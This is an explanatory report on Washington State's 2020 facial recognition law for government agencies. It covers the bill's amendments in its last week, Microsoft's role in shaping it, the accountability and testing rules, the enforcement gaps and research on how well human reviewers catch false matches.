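# Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law and its use as a model for state AI legislation

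## How the law was made and what was removed from it

Senate Bill 6280 is a Washington State law that allows state and local government agencies to use facial recognition under certain conditions. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, it took effect on 1 July 2021, and it now forms chapter 43.386 of the state code. It was the first US state law to set general rules for government use of the technology. An agency must publish a report on the system, vendors must allow outside testing of their products, and a trained person must be able to overrule the system in important decisions. Agencies generally need a warrant or court order to track people with it.

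Microsoft, which develops facial recognition software and lobbied for the bill, called the law "an early and important model" for others. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington had wanted a moratorium and called the law inadequate. The bill had changed a good deal in its last week in the legislature, and several gaps in the present law date from that week.

### How facial recognition works

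Legislative staff briefly explained the technology to members in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The software finds a face in an image, separates it from the background and measures its features, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the cheekbones. It then turns these measurements into a numerical code called a template. To compare two faces, the software compares their templates and reports a match if their similarity meets a threshold that someone has to choose.

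One-to-one verification checks whether a face belongs to the person someone claims to be, as when a phone unlocks or a border officer checks a passport. One-to-many identification searches a gallery, a stored set of templates, to find out whose face it is. Police use facial recognition mostly for identification.

A facial recognition system can wrongly report that two images show the same person, which is a false match, or it can miss a real match. A stricter setting reduces false matches but increases missed ones. False matches also become more likely as the gallery being searched grows. If the software confuses two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, the risk in a one-to-one check is small. But a search through a gallery of 100,000 strangers makes 100,000 comparisons, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. A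 coalition letter from the ACLU of Washington (2020) cited a December 2019 federal study that found false matches were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African faces than for white ones.

The law defines a "facial recognition service" as technology that an agency uses to identify, verify or persistently track people by their facial features.

### A moratorium or rules

In December 2018, before Washington had a bill, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments to start passing facial recognition laws in 2019. His Microsoft essay, *Facial recognition*, named three dangers: biased outcomes, loss of privacy and mass surveillance by the state. His case for rules was partly economic. Customers could not tell a biased product from a good one unless outsiders could test it, and some vendors resisted testing. Companies that held back from harmful sales would lose business to those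 that did not. A legal minimum would remove that pressure, and legislators could start with a modest law and improve it as they learned.

The ACLU of Washington responded within days in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018). It accepted Smith's account of the dangers but rejected his remedy because he took widespread adoption for granted. It argued that the public should first decide whether it wanted the technology at all. Better accuracy would not resolve its objections, it said, because police would still be searching with data from a system that already watched some communities more than others. It also pointed out that Smith's surveillance proposal restricted the tracking of specified individuals but not the general scanning of crowds.

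Representative Cindy Ryu and a bipartisan group of co-sponsors introduced House Bill 1654 in January 2019. It barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until certain conditions were met, including a report from the attorney general certifying that systems in use were equally accurate across race, skin tone, gender and age. The ACLU had drafted the bill, according to a WIRED report summarised in Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. Microsoft lobbied against it and backed a broad privacy bill that the company had helped draft.

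Neither bill passed. The House Appropriations Committee cut the moratorium down to one rule. The resulting bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), would have barred police from using a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. It died in the House Rules Committee. The privacy bill passed the Senate, but House members added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their systems worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft then opposed the House version, and the two chambers could not agree.

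In January 2020 supporters of regulation divided their work between two Senate bills. The Washington Privacy Act, Senate Bill 6281, covered private companies, and Senator Joe Nguyen's Senate Bill 6280 covered government. In the House, Representative Debra Entenman proposed a new moratorium, House Bill 2856. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020), the bill would have barred facial recognition from government use and from shops, hotels and other public places until 1 July 2023, and set up a task force to recommend permanent rules. All nine members of the House technology committee, including Republicans, backed it. The bill went to the Rules Committee on 6 February and did not advance further.

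The disagreement was over whether to halt agencies' use of facial recognition in the meantime or regulate it. According to the ACLU's letter, at least 26 agencies in the state had already used the technology, with little public debate. The letter's signers wanted agencies to stop so that the communities most exposed to surveillance could help decide. Nguyen thought the existing use called for immediate checks instead, saying in Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) that agencies were using the technology with little thought for its moral implications.

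Both positions had a practical weakness. The moratorium would have expired in 2023 even if the legislature had written nothing to replace it, and its supporters asked for an amendment to keep it in force until the state met set conditions. Regulated use depended on agencies following the rules and on someone noticing when they didn't.

### Who supported the bill

Nguyen and a Microsoft representative were the only witnesses who spoke for the bill at the Senate hearing in January and the House technology committee's hearing in February. Nguyen was himself a program manager at Microsoft. He could also work there because Washington's legislature is part-time, and many members hold other jobs.

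Some opponents thought the bill was too weak, including the ACLU, two associations of public defenders and criminal defence lawyers, and the Washington chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). One witness compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses but is otherwise extremely dangerous. Others objected that the bill required reports but had no consequence for failing to submit them, and that it restricted one narrow kind of surveillance but no others.

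The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs thought the bill too strict. The police argued that a warrant was unnecessary for scanning faces in a public place because nobody expects privacy there. They had also opposed the moratorium, arguing that officers treat a match as a lead, much like an anonymous tip. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, also testified against the bill. Legislative staff summarised the House testimony without naming the speakers, but some of the arguments clearly came from the industry. These were that the testing rule would burden small developers, who should be able to rely on federal tests instead, and that the law should not cover people who choose one-to-one verification to enter a building.

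### What the last week changed

The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 18 on 19 February. The House passed a rewritten version by 63 to 33 on 6 March. The Senate refused the changes, the House insisted on them, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee to negotiate. The next steps all happened on 12 March, according to LegiScan's *WA SB6280* (2020). The Senate declined to adopt the committee's first report. The chambers reappointed the same six negotiators, who produced a second report that afternoon. Both chambers then passed it, the House by 53 to 43 and the Senate by 27 to 21.

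The comparison below sets the House version against the enacted law as staff summarised it in the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). "Legislative authority" means the elected or appointed body above the agency, which is a city or county council, a port commission or, for state agencies, the Technology Services Board.

| Matter | House version, 6 March 2020 | Enacted law |
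|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to use facial recognition | Legislative authority must approve it | Agency files it; no approval |
| Accountability report on the system | Legislative authority must adopt it in a public meeting before use | Agency publishes and submits it; no vote |
| Annual report on use, compliance and violations | Required | None |
| Systems already in use | Agency must suspend them until it complies | No suspension clause |
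| Lawsuits against agencies | Injured person may seek a court order and legal fees | None |
| Private companies | Notice, consent, testing and human review; damages of at least $7,500 per violation | None |
| Surveillance | Warrant for any surveillance, with narrow exceptions | Warrant or court order for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification and persistent tracking, except in exigent circumstances |
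| Match as sole basis for probable cause | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Start date | 90 days after the session | 1 July 2021 |

The first two losses matter most for how the law works. Under the House version, a city council could have refused a police department's plan at the notice stage and again when the report was ready. Under the enacted law, the council receives the notice and the report, but the statute gives it no power to refuse the plan. The House version's council veto resembled a rival bill from Representative Zack Hudgins, House Bill 2761, which the Association of Washington Cities' *House and Senate consider differing facial recognition bills* (2020) summarised as requiring police to get their city council's explicit permission.

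Dropping the annual report is odder. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) shows that the Senate's own February version had also required one, so the negotiators removed a duty that both chambers had approved. The right to sue offered court orders and legal fees against agencies but no damages; the $7,500 minimum applied only to companies. Still, the right to sue was the bill's only private right of action against government, and without it the law has no enforcement clause.

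Some changes strengthened the bill. The final text restored a duty to update accountability reports every two years, which the House had dropped. It also bars police from running a sketch through the system, a limit that does not appear in the summary of the House version. Several House additions stayed: the notice of intent itself, the probable cause rule from the 2019 moratorium bill, reports on the demographics of people named in warrant applications, and the inclusion of civil rights among the consequential decisions that need human review. The Senate had restricted only "ongoing" surveillance and the House had restricted all surveillance; the final law falls between the two.

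### Did a Microsoft employee write the law?

Much of the press coverage focused on Nguyen's job. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* says the law "was written by a Microsoft employee". OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law* makes the same claim in its headline, but the article establishes only that Nguyen sponsored the bill.

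Some evidence supports the claim. A January 2020 WIRED report, reposted as MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, found that the facial recognition rules in that year's two Senate bills mostly matched Smith's 2018 proposals. Some of the wording matches too. Smith had asked vendors to offer "an application programming interface or other technical capability" for outside tests, which would let a tester's software send images and get results back. The enacted law uses nearly the same phrase. "Meaningful human review" also appears in Smith's essay, as does an exception to the warrant rule for emergencies involving "imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury to a person". The staff summary of the Senate's February version repeats that exception word for word.

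That last phrase also shows the limits of the claim, because the House struck out the exception and the enacted law refers instead to "exigent circumstances", an established legal standard. Legislators changed the text in a Senate committee, on the Senate and House floors, and in two rounds of conference. The six negotiators included Nguyen, but also Entenman, who sponsored the moratorium, and Hudgins, who had wanted councils to decide. Microsoft said it was one of dozens of organisations that legislators invited to comment on early drafts. Nguyen told WIRED that the bill came from worry about misuse, not from the day job, and that it would need many other votes to pass.

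Microsoft supplied much of the design and one of its employees sponsored the bill, but other legislators then added and removed a good deal, so saying that Microsoft "wrote" the law goes too far. The bill reports do not record who asked for the final cuts, and crediting them to Microsoft would be a guess. There was still a conflict of interest, because the sponsor worked for a company that developed the product the bill regulated. That company was also the bill's only outside supporter at the two main hearings.

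### The veto and what followed

Inslee signed the bill but vetoed the section that created a task force on facial recognition, saying that the legislature had not funded it. In the House version, the task force had 21 members, eight of them from organisations representing consumers or communities with a history of being under surveillance. It was to study the technology's accuracy, judge whether state law was adequate and report by 30 September 2021. The ACLU of Washington called the task force a "minimum provision" and said that its loss removed any semblance of community oversight. The annual reports had also been removed, so the law no longer scheduled any review of whether it was working.

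Smith welcomed the law that day in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. Smith wrote that debates elsewhere had stalled over whether to ban the technology, while Washington had made progress by asking how to use it. Ten weeks later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, reported that the company was not selling to them at the time. The announcement made no exception for states with a law like Washington's, which counts against the claim that the law was a sufficient model. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, replied that Microsoft should also stop promoting state bills that would legitimise police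 use. By August 2025 Congress had still not passed a facial recognition law, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025).

In 2020 the legislature considered rules for private companies in two bills, the House version of Nguyen's SB 6280 and the Washington Privacy Act, but enacted them in neither. *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (Pozza and Garriott, 2020) recounts that the legislature failed to agree on the Privacy Act that March. Microsoft had supported the Privacy Act, including its requirement that companies get permission before adding a face to a database. The attorney general would have enforced that bill's rules, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. The House version of SB 6280 would have let an injured person recover at least $7,500 in court.

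SB 6280 does not apply to shops or landlords. A 2017 state law requires a business to give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later use before it enrols someone's biometric data in a database for commercial purposes. But its definition of biometric data excludes data from photographs, which is a large exception for facial recognition because the technology works from images. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (July 2026) described a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in, under a headline calling the technology "virtually unregulated in Washington".

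## Public reports and testing before use

Most of the requirements that survived the negotiations of March 2020 concern disclosure. An agency must explain a facial recognition system to the public before using it, and must test the system before relying on it for important decisions. The full rules are in the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, and are easiest to follow through a hypothetical case.

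### From notice to launch

Suppose that the police department of a Washington city wants software to compare stills from shop cameras with a gallery of 100,000 booking photographs. It starts by filing a notice of intent with the city council. The notice has to specify a purpose, such as identifying robbery suspects, but the law sets no form or length for it. The council does not vote. As soon as the department has filed the notice, it can start on the accountability report, which must cover at least the following:

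- the product's name, vendor and version, and what it can and cannot do, including foreseeable capabilities that the department does not plan to use
- the data that the system takes in and produces, and how the department collects and processes it
- the purpose, the decisions that the system will make or support, and any evidence for the claimed benefits
- a policy on who may use the system and when, how long the department keeps data, how it secures and deletes data, and who else gets access
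- the department's testing procedures
- the rate of false matches, possible effects on protected groups, and how the department will deal with error rates above one percent
- possible effects on civil rights and liberties, and the steps that the department will take to reduce them and prevent unauthorised use
- how people can give feedback and how the department will respond

The department must also make vendors disclose any complaints or reports of bias about their product. The report has to name the vendor and version, so the department must choose a product before finishing the report, but it may not buy it until the report exists.

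The department must then allow a public comment period and hold at least three community consultation meetings. The law sets no minimum length for the comment period. Afterward, the department must "consider the issues raised", but it does not have to respond to them or change anything.

The department must post the final report on its website, send it to the council and make it known to the public at least 90 days before the system goes into operational use. The chapter requires the council only to post the report on its own website, because the final law omits the council votes that were in the House version. A council that dislikes the plan can still use whatever control it has over the city's budget and contracts, but if it does nothing, the system can go ahead.

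The department must update the report and resubmit it every two years. If it later wants to use the same software for a new purpose, such as finding missing people, it must seek public comment and consultation again before adopting an updated report. It is less clear whether a routine update requires new meetings. The House committee's version of the bill required comment and consultation for every update, according to the Washington State Legislature's staff report, but the enacted text expressly requires them only for a new purpose. The state privacy office's training slides, *The good, the bad, and the regulated*, also mention consultation only for new uses.

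### Testing in the field

The law requires an agency to test facial recognition "in operational conditions" before using it to make consequential decisions, which include those about criminal justice, housing, employment, health care and several other areas. Software that does well on posed photographs may do badly on a dim still from a shop's ceiling camera. Legislative staff told House members that systems perform better when the images being compared come from similar settings, particularly in one-to-many searches. A useful test would therefore use the agency's own stills and gallery.

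The law sets no sample size or passing score for the test. It tells the agency to get the best results by following the developer's guidance, so the vendor sets part of the standard. A department that treats each match as only a lead might also argue that it does not use the software to make decisions and so does not need to test it.

Timing is another weakness. The accountability report must describe the testing procedures but does not have to include results. The department needs a working copy of the software to run a field test, so the natural time for one is the 90 days after the report is published, when the comment period has already closed. The law does not require the department to publish the results of that test.

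### An independent test that nobody has to run

Another testing rule applies to every system an agency deploys, whether or not it makes consequential decisions. The agency must require the vendor to provide a programming interface, or another technical means of the vendor's choice, so that outsiders can test the product for inaccuracy and "unfair performance differences" between groups. The law defines these groups by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age, disability and other protected characteristics.

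If a test finds "material" and unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The tester must disclose enough of the method and data for the vendor to reproduce the test in full. The vendor does not have to reveal proprietary data or increase its risk of cyberattack, and the agency does not have to supply any data.

The agency must demand an interface for testing and the vendor must provide one, but the law doesn't require anyone to run the tests. A university or advocacy group could run them, though it would need a large set of labelled face images and would have to be willing to give them to the vendor. If nobody does, the 90-day period never begins, and a vendor whose product works badly for some groups hasn't broken any rule in the chapter.

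Vendors and civil-liberties groups both objected to this rule at the House hearing in February 2020, for different reasons. Vendors complained that most small developers write software for governments and do not make it publicly available. They wanted to rely instead on federal tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the enacted law does not include that option.

Critics on the other side pointed out that the rule does not account for overlapping groups. A system might work well on average for women and for Black people but poorly for Black women. The bill also did not specify who would approve a vendor's plan or what would happen if the plan failed, and critics expected companies to use its loopholes to block effective testing. They also objected that outside tests could take place while agencies were already using a product, so the people it misidentified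 most often would be harmed while it was being tested.

The negotiators fixed little of this, but they did remove one condition. Under the House committee's version, a vendor had to act only if it judged, "acting reasonably", that the test was valid. The vendors' request would also have helped, because it would have named NIST as a tester with a standard method. A NIST laboratory test cannot show how a product performs on one department's cameras, so it would not have been enough alone, but it would have been better than an interface that no one uses.

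### One percent of what?

The accountability report must explain how the agency will address error rates, "determined independently, greater than one percent". An agency may still use a system with a higher error rate, as long as the report explains what the agency will do about it. The clause also does not specify what the agency should count.

Suppose a product has a false match rate of 0.01% per comparison, so it wrongly matches two strangers about once in every 10,000 comparisons. The imagined department compares each search image with a gallery of 100,000 faces, which yields about ten false matches per search (100,000 × 0.0001 = 10). The error rate per comparison is a hundredth of the threshold, so the department has nothing to explain if errors are counted that way. The error rate is far above the threshold if it is instead the chance that a search returns at least one false match.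 If the comparisons are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or more than 99.99%.

If the one percent threshold applies to each search, then to stay below it with this gallery, the product could confuse strangers only about once in ten million comparisons. If the threshold applies to each comparison, a product at exactly one percent would return about 1,000 wrong faces per search, and the department would not have to explain the errors.

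This problem does not arise in one-to-one verification, because each check involves a single comparison. Police identification software makes errors even harder to count, because it often returns a ranked list of a fixed length. Most faces on such a list are bound to be wrong, and whether they count as errors depends on what the officer does with the list.

The clause has other gaps. "Error rates" could include missed matches as well as false ones. An average below one percent could hide a much higher rate for one group. The rate must also come from an independent source, but the chapter does not require anyone to produce it. An agency could resolve most of these problems by publishing the rate per comparison, the size of its gallery and the expected number of false matches per search, which the law permits but does not require.

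### Systems that need no report

If a system was under contract on 1 July 2021, the reporting rules apply only once the agency renews or extends the contract. Inslee signed the bill 15 months before that date, so agencies had time to sign contracts that would be exempt.

The exemption for agencies with existing contracts covers only the section on notices and reports, so the rules on testing, training and human review applied to old systems from the day the law took effect. *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), from the Security Industry Association, the vendors' trade group, overstated the exemption by advising that these agencies did not have to comply with "the law's mandates" until renewal. *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, written for Washington's local governments by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises them, was closer to the law's text, saying that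 agencies already using the technology would have to study it once their current contract expired.

An agency must meet the reporting rules "upon renewal or extension", but the enacted law lacks the House's clause suspending existing systems. A careful agency would publish its report 90 days before the contract ran out, but another could keep its system running and argue that the waiting period applies only to systems not yet in use. An agency with a permanent licence might never have a renewal that triggers the rules.

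Some uses are exempt from the whole chapter. If a federal rule requires an agency to use a particular system, or the agency helps a federal agency verify travellers at an airport or seaport, it only has to report the use to its legislative authority. The state Department of Licensing does not have to file anything under the chapter for the system it uses to compare faces and make sure that no applicant holds a second licence under another name.

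A purchase in Spokane County shows another, apparently lawful, way to avoid the reports. Brandon Block's July 2023 investigation, republished as InvestigateWest's *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech*, found that the sheriff's office had acquired $150,000 video analysis software whose maker advertises facial recognition. Deputies said they had asked for that feature to be disabled. One county commissioner told colleagues that the county would not use it under the contract, and they approved the purchase unanimously with no further public discussion. The law covers technology that an agency "uses" to identify, verify or track people, so software with the feature switched off probably needs no report. Switching it on would require one, but outsiders might not be able to tell that the agency had done so.

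### What agencies have filed

State agencies file their notices and reports with the Technology Services Board, which must post them. Washington Technology Solutions lists them publicly on its *Facial Recognition* page. Local agencies file with their own council or commission. The chapter creates no statewide list of those local filings, so a full count would require checking the website of every city, county and port in Washington.

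Washington Technology Solutions, the state's central technology agency, issued a notice of its own. In the *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (Kehoe, 2023), dated 28 August, the agency's director described plans to replace the service residents use to log in to state websites. The new service might let residents choose to verify their identity by face or voice. The agency had already discussed possible bias and unequal access with the state's Office of Equity and Department of Services for the Blind. It had not decided to use facial recognition, and promised to follow the chapter's reporting and consultation rules if it did.

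The agency filed this notice about as early as it could, and the planned use, optional one-to-one verification, is among the mildest the law covers. The agency also runs the mailbox to which state agencies send their filings, so it was reporting to itself. The notice is therefore evidence that a cautious agency will follow the procedure for an uncontroversial project, but it is weak evidence of what a police department would do.

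No accountability report by a city, county or police department under the chapter has been found, though one may be posted on a council's website. Departments with older systems are the obvious places to look. Police in Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016, according to emails the ACLU published, and Block could not establish whether they still used it. Atlas of Surveillance's *Pierce County Police Department*, an entry in a national database of police technology, lists a system in use since 2008 at a cost of $6,500 a year. If the county has kept the system under an annual contract, the first renewal after the law took effect would have come by mid-2022, and a report would have been due.

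The Port of Seattle committed to more than the state law requires. Port of Seattle's *Port Permanently Bans Facial Recognition, Other Biometrics for Law Enforcement* (2021) announced that in July 2021 its commissioners had permanently banned facial recognition for policing, security and mass surveillance at port facilities. For the remaining uses, Port of Seattle's *How do I know that facial recognition is being used properly* promised an annual accountability report covering complaints, accuracy for different groups and suspected violations. The first report was due in December 2021, but in April 2026 the page still told readers to check back for it. The port may have published the report elsewhere, and the state law does not require annual reports, particularly for the exempt work of checking travellers.

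A shortage of local reports does not prove that agencies are breaking the law. Some may have stopped using facial recognition, and others may still be working under old contracts. Bellingham's voters banned the technology for their city in 2021, and King County banned it for county departments that year, though not for city police within the county, so those governments have little to report. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency that hasn't reported is breaking the law, and the chapter does not assign anyone to find out.

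### What happens to an agency that ignores the rules

When the bill became law, the ACLU of Washington warned that if agencies did not follow it, "nothing will happen to them". That is accurate, since the chapter sets no fines, creates no right to sue, and assigns no official to investigate. Agencies must keep records good enough for an audit of their compliance, but no one has to carry out the audit. The negotiators cut the annual report, the one document in which an agency would have had to list its own suspected violations. The cities had wanted less reporting too, but Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020) shows that they asked for an annual report in place of several. The legislature instead cut the annual report and kept the others.

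The ACLU's warning is a little too strong as a prediction. A council can question its police chief or withhold money, and a resident could ask a court to order an agency to perform a duty that the statute clearly imposes. But that resident would first have to find out about the breach, pay for the case and persuade a judge to hear it without a provision in the chapter to rely on. King County's ban handles this better because it includes a private right of action, as Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff country offices* reported.

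Block's investigation, two years after the law took effect, mentions no lawsuit, audit or penalty under it. *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (FOX 13 Seattle, 2026) describes an audit of the city's police surveillance network by New York University's law school. The audit recommended warrants for tracking a person's past movements and warned of unlogged AI searches, but it did not check compliance with this chapter. The legislature also seems not to have revisited the rules. In the Washington State Legislature's text, every section still cited only the 2020 act as its source in September 2023, and the reporting section was unchanged in October 2025.

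The ACLU also claimed that agencies could use facial recognition while they were still writing the report. This is true only of systems under contract on 1 July 2021, which could run without any report until renewal and perhaps, given the gap described above, for a while after it. These include systems at police departments that were already using the technology when the law passed. For a new system, the agency must complete the report before it develops, buys or uses the technology, and the 90-day wait also applies.

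The state law has no enforcer, so outsiders have to discover violations. Seattle has a stricter surveillance ordinance, with a public list of technologies and a civilian board that reviews reports on them. Even there, it took a records request from a member of the public in June 2020 to reveal evidence that detectives had used Clearview AI, a face search engine built on billions of images from the web. The ACLU of Washington told the city that this violated the ordinance. The use dated from at least September 2019, before the state law applied, but a similar breach of the state law would probably be discovered the same way, if at all.

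In 2026 Washington regulated police use of automated licence plate readers differently from facial recognition. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Spokane Public Radio, 2026) reported that the new law limits the purposes for which police may use the readers and generally requires them to delete the data after 21 days. Violating its restrictions can be a gross misdemeanour, according to KIRO 7's *Pierce County Sheriff’s Office deactivates its automated license plate readers*, and the sheriff there switched the system off in response to the law. Agencies must also register. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists each agency's name, filing date and policy in *Registered ALPR Systems*, though it has not verified what the agencies certified. The list shows that Auburn's police filed on 7 July 2026, but no similar page shows whether they still use facial recognition.

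## Human review and limits on police use

Once an agency starts using a facial recognition system, the law relies largely on the agency's own staff to catch the system's mistakes. The agency must ensure that every consequential decision that uses the system is "subject to meaningful human review". Police must also follow separate rules on surveillance, arrests and evidence.

### What counts as meaningful review

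The enacted text, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), defines meaningful human review as "review or oversight" by one or more people with the required training and the authority to change the decision. Such review applies to decisions that give or deny someone credit, insurance, housing, education, a job, health care, or basic necessities such as food and water. It also applies to decisions about criminal justice, which the Legislature's staff summary leaves off its list, and to any that affect civil rights.

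Agencies must periodically train everyone who operates the system or handles personal data from it. The training covers what the system can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output and, where relevant, the human review requirement. The law sets no minimum hours and does not require a test of whether trainees can compare faces.

Suppose a county office checks applicants for emergency housing by comparing a new photo with the one on their identity card. The software fails to match a woman to her own card. An employee clicks to confirm the result, and the office turns her away. If the employee was trained and could have overruled the software, the office has arguably complied with the human review requirement.

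The employee does not have to spend a minimum amount of time on the case, look at the two photographs, form an opinion before seeing the software's result, or write down a reason for agreeing with it. Nobody has to tell the woman that facial recognition played a part, so she may not know what to challenge.

The definition also leaves unclear when the review has to happen. "Subject to" review could mean that someone checks each decision before it takes effect, or only that someone can look at it later if the applicant complains. "Oversight" might also cover a supervisor who monitors the system without examining individual cases. An agency can set stricter rules in its accountability report, but the definition does not require it to.

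### Denying services by face match

The ACLU of Washington objected that the law's human review clause lets agencies use facial recognition to deny people housing, health care, food and water, as long as a person has loosely reviewed the decision. It warned that reviewers have their own biases and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. It argued that even a well-defined review would not justify using the technology for such decisions.

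The counterargument is that the clause gives agencies no new power. Without it, an agency that already used facial recognition could refuse someone based only on the computer's result. An older state law requires state agencies to give notice and get consent before they collect biometric identifiers, but according to the staff summary, it exempts information derived from photographs. Senator Nguyen had made a similar argument for the bill as a whole.

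The reply is right about the legal effect, but the legislature could have forbidden agencies to refuse food or shelter because of a face match. Regulating those decisions instead made them look acceptable, and an agency can now cite the review as its safeguard. The review protects people only to the extent that reviewers notice when the software is wrong.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, including Washington's, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give false reassurance about faulty systems. The evidence included London police officers who trusted face matches too much. Green counted Washington's law among seven policies that call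 for "meaningful" human input and wrote that none of them defined it. Washington's law does include a definition, but it adds only training and authority, so most of the criticism still applies.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested the problem with faces. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first decided alone whether a pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and could change their own answer.

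The system's help raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system would have done better alone, because participants overruled many of its correct answers. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 31% when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45% when they had two or five, although the difference between the time limits was not statistically significant. People who had been guessing were the most likely to switch to the system's wrong answer. The faces also left the screen before participants answered, so they could not look again. Washington's definition does not guarantee that a reviewer sees the faces at all.

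The way a system displays its results also affects human reviewers. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), the system made no mistakes on the test. None of the participants matched its perfect score, although they knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Compared with participants who saw a similarity score, those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" and became overconfident on difficult pairs.

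A confidence score can also mislead. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people playing police examiners each compared a picture of a robber with three candidates from a simulated search, none of whom was the robber. When the researchers gave the candidates random confidence scores, participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick that candidate.

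Biographical details seemed to have a stronger effect than scores. In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen candidate as having committed similar crimes. That candidate received 51% of the identifications, against 26% and 23% for the other two. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the comparison between scores and biographies is uncertain. Although participants could answer "none of them", 74% picked an innocent person in the first task and 57% did in the second.

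The most encouraging results come from an October 2026 experiment sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026). The researchers gave 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as similar, including false matches at several security settings. Reviewers caught about 79% of the false matches at the strictest setting, where two strangers have to look very alike to pass, and more than 91% at the loosest. The researchers did not show reviewers the system's answer, and expect that doing so could make them miss more false matches. The photographs were also much better than a typical still from a shop camera.

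Strict settings are still much safer for police to use, even though human review removes a smaller share of the errors that remain. In a gallery of 100,000 strangers, software that confuses two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons returns about 100 wrong faces per search, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them leave eight or nine. At one in 100,000, a search returns about one wrong face, and reviewers who miss 21% leave about one for every five searches. This is a rough illustration because the experiment tested single pairs, not lists of candidates.

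Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers accepted only 67% of the genuine matches. The pairs were deliberately hard and most were mismatches, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Still, the result is worrying for the woman at the housing office, who needs a reviewer to recognise her when the software does not.

Participants in all four studies were members of the public, whereas Washington requires training. But training may help less than it seems. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, though one study of German officers found that they did better, and specialist facial examiners reliably do well. Stewart and Kukucka say the benefits of training are small and inconsistent. They recommend hiding the scores and irrelevant biographical details, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person check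 the result without seeing the first person's answer. A Washington agency could do all of this under the present law, and it would probably help more than another hour of training.

### When police need a warrant

An agency needs a warrant to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance, real-time or near real-time identification, or persistent tracking, except in an emergency ("exigent circumstances"). Ongoing surveillance means following a specified person's movements through public places over time, live or in recordings. Persistent tracking means following someone the agency has not identified. Tracking becomes persistent once the agency has kept the person's face template for more than 48 hours or linked the tracking data to other data that could reveal who the person is.

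Police need only a court order to use facial recognition in cases involving missing or dead people. A judge can issue the order without hearing from anyone else if an officer certifies, and the judge finds, that the results are likely to be relevant to finding or identifying the person. This standard is easier to meet than the one for a criminal search warrant.

Most police searches fall outside these rules. Suppose that someone robs a shop on Monday, and on Thursday a detective compares one still from the shop's camera with a gallery of booking photographs. The detective is not identifying anyone in real time, because the picture is three days old. Nor is this ongoing surveillance, since the definition excludes "a single recognition or attempted recognition" with no attempt to track the person afterwards. The detective needs no warrant, even if the search covers every booking photograph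 in the county. Small changes to the case alter the answer:

| What the police do | Warrant needed, outside an emergency? |
|---|---|
| Search once with Monday's still on Thursday | No |
| Scan live street cameras for the robber's face | Yes |
| Search a month of recordings to trace the robber's movements | Yes |
| Follow an unidentified face across cameras, keeping its template for three days | Yes |
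| Identify each person in last week's recording of a crowd, without tracking anyone | Apparently not |

The law does not define "near real-time", so a search with an hour-old picture may or may not count. According to the Security Industry Association, the rule appears to require a warrant even for a single live identification.

That reading also partly answers the ACLU of Washington's claim that agencies could scan whole crowds at stadiums or places of worship without restriction. Police would need a warrant to identify people in a live crowd, though apparently not to identify them later from a recording. With or without a warrant, the law bars police from choosing whom to scan based on religion, political views, race, immigration status or attendance at a lawful event, and from using the system to record anyone's exercise of First Amendment rights, such as free speech and worship. However,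 someone who objects would have to show why the police ran the search.

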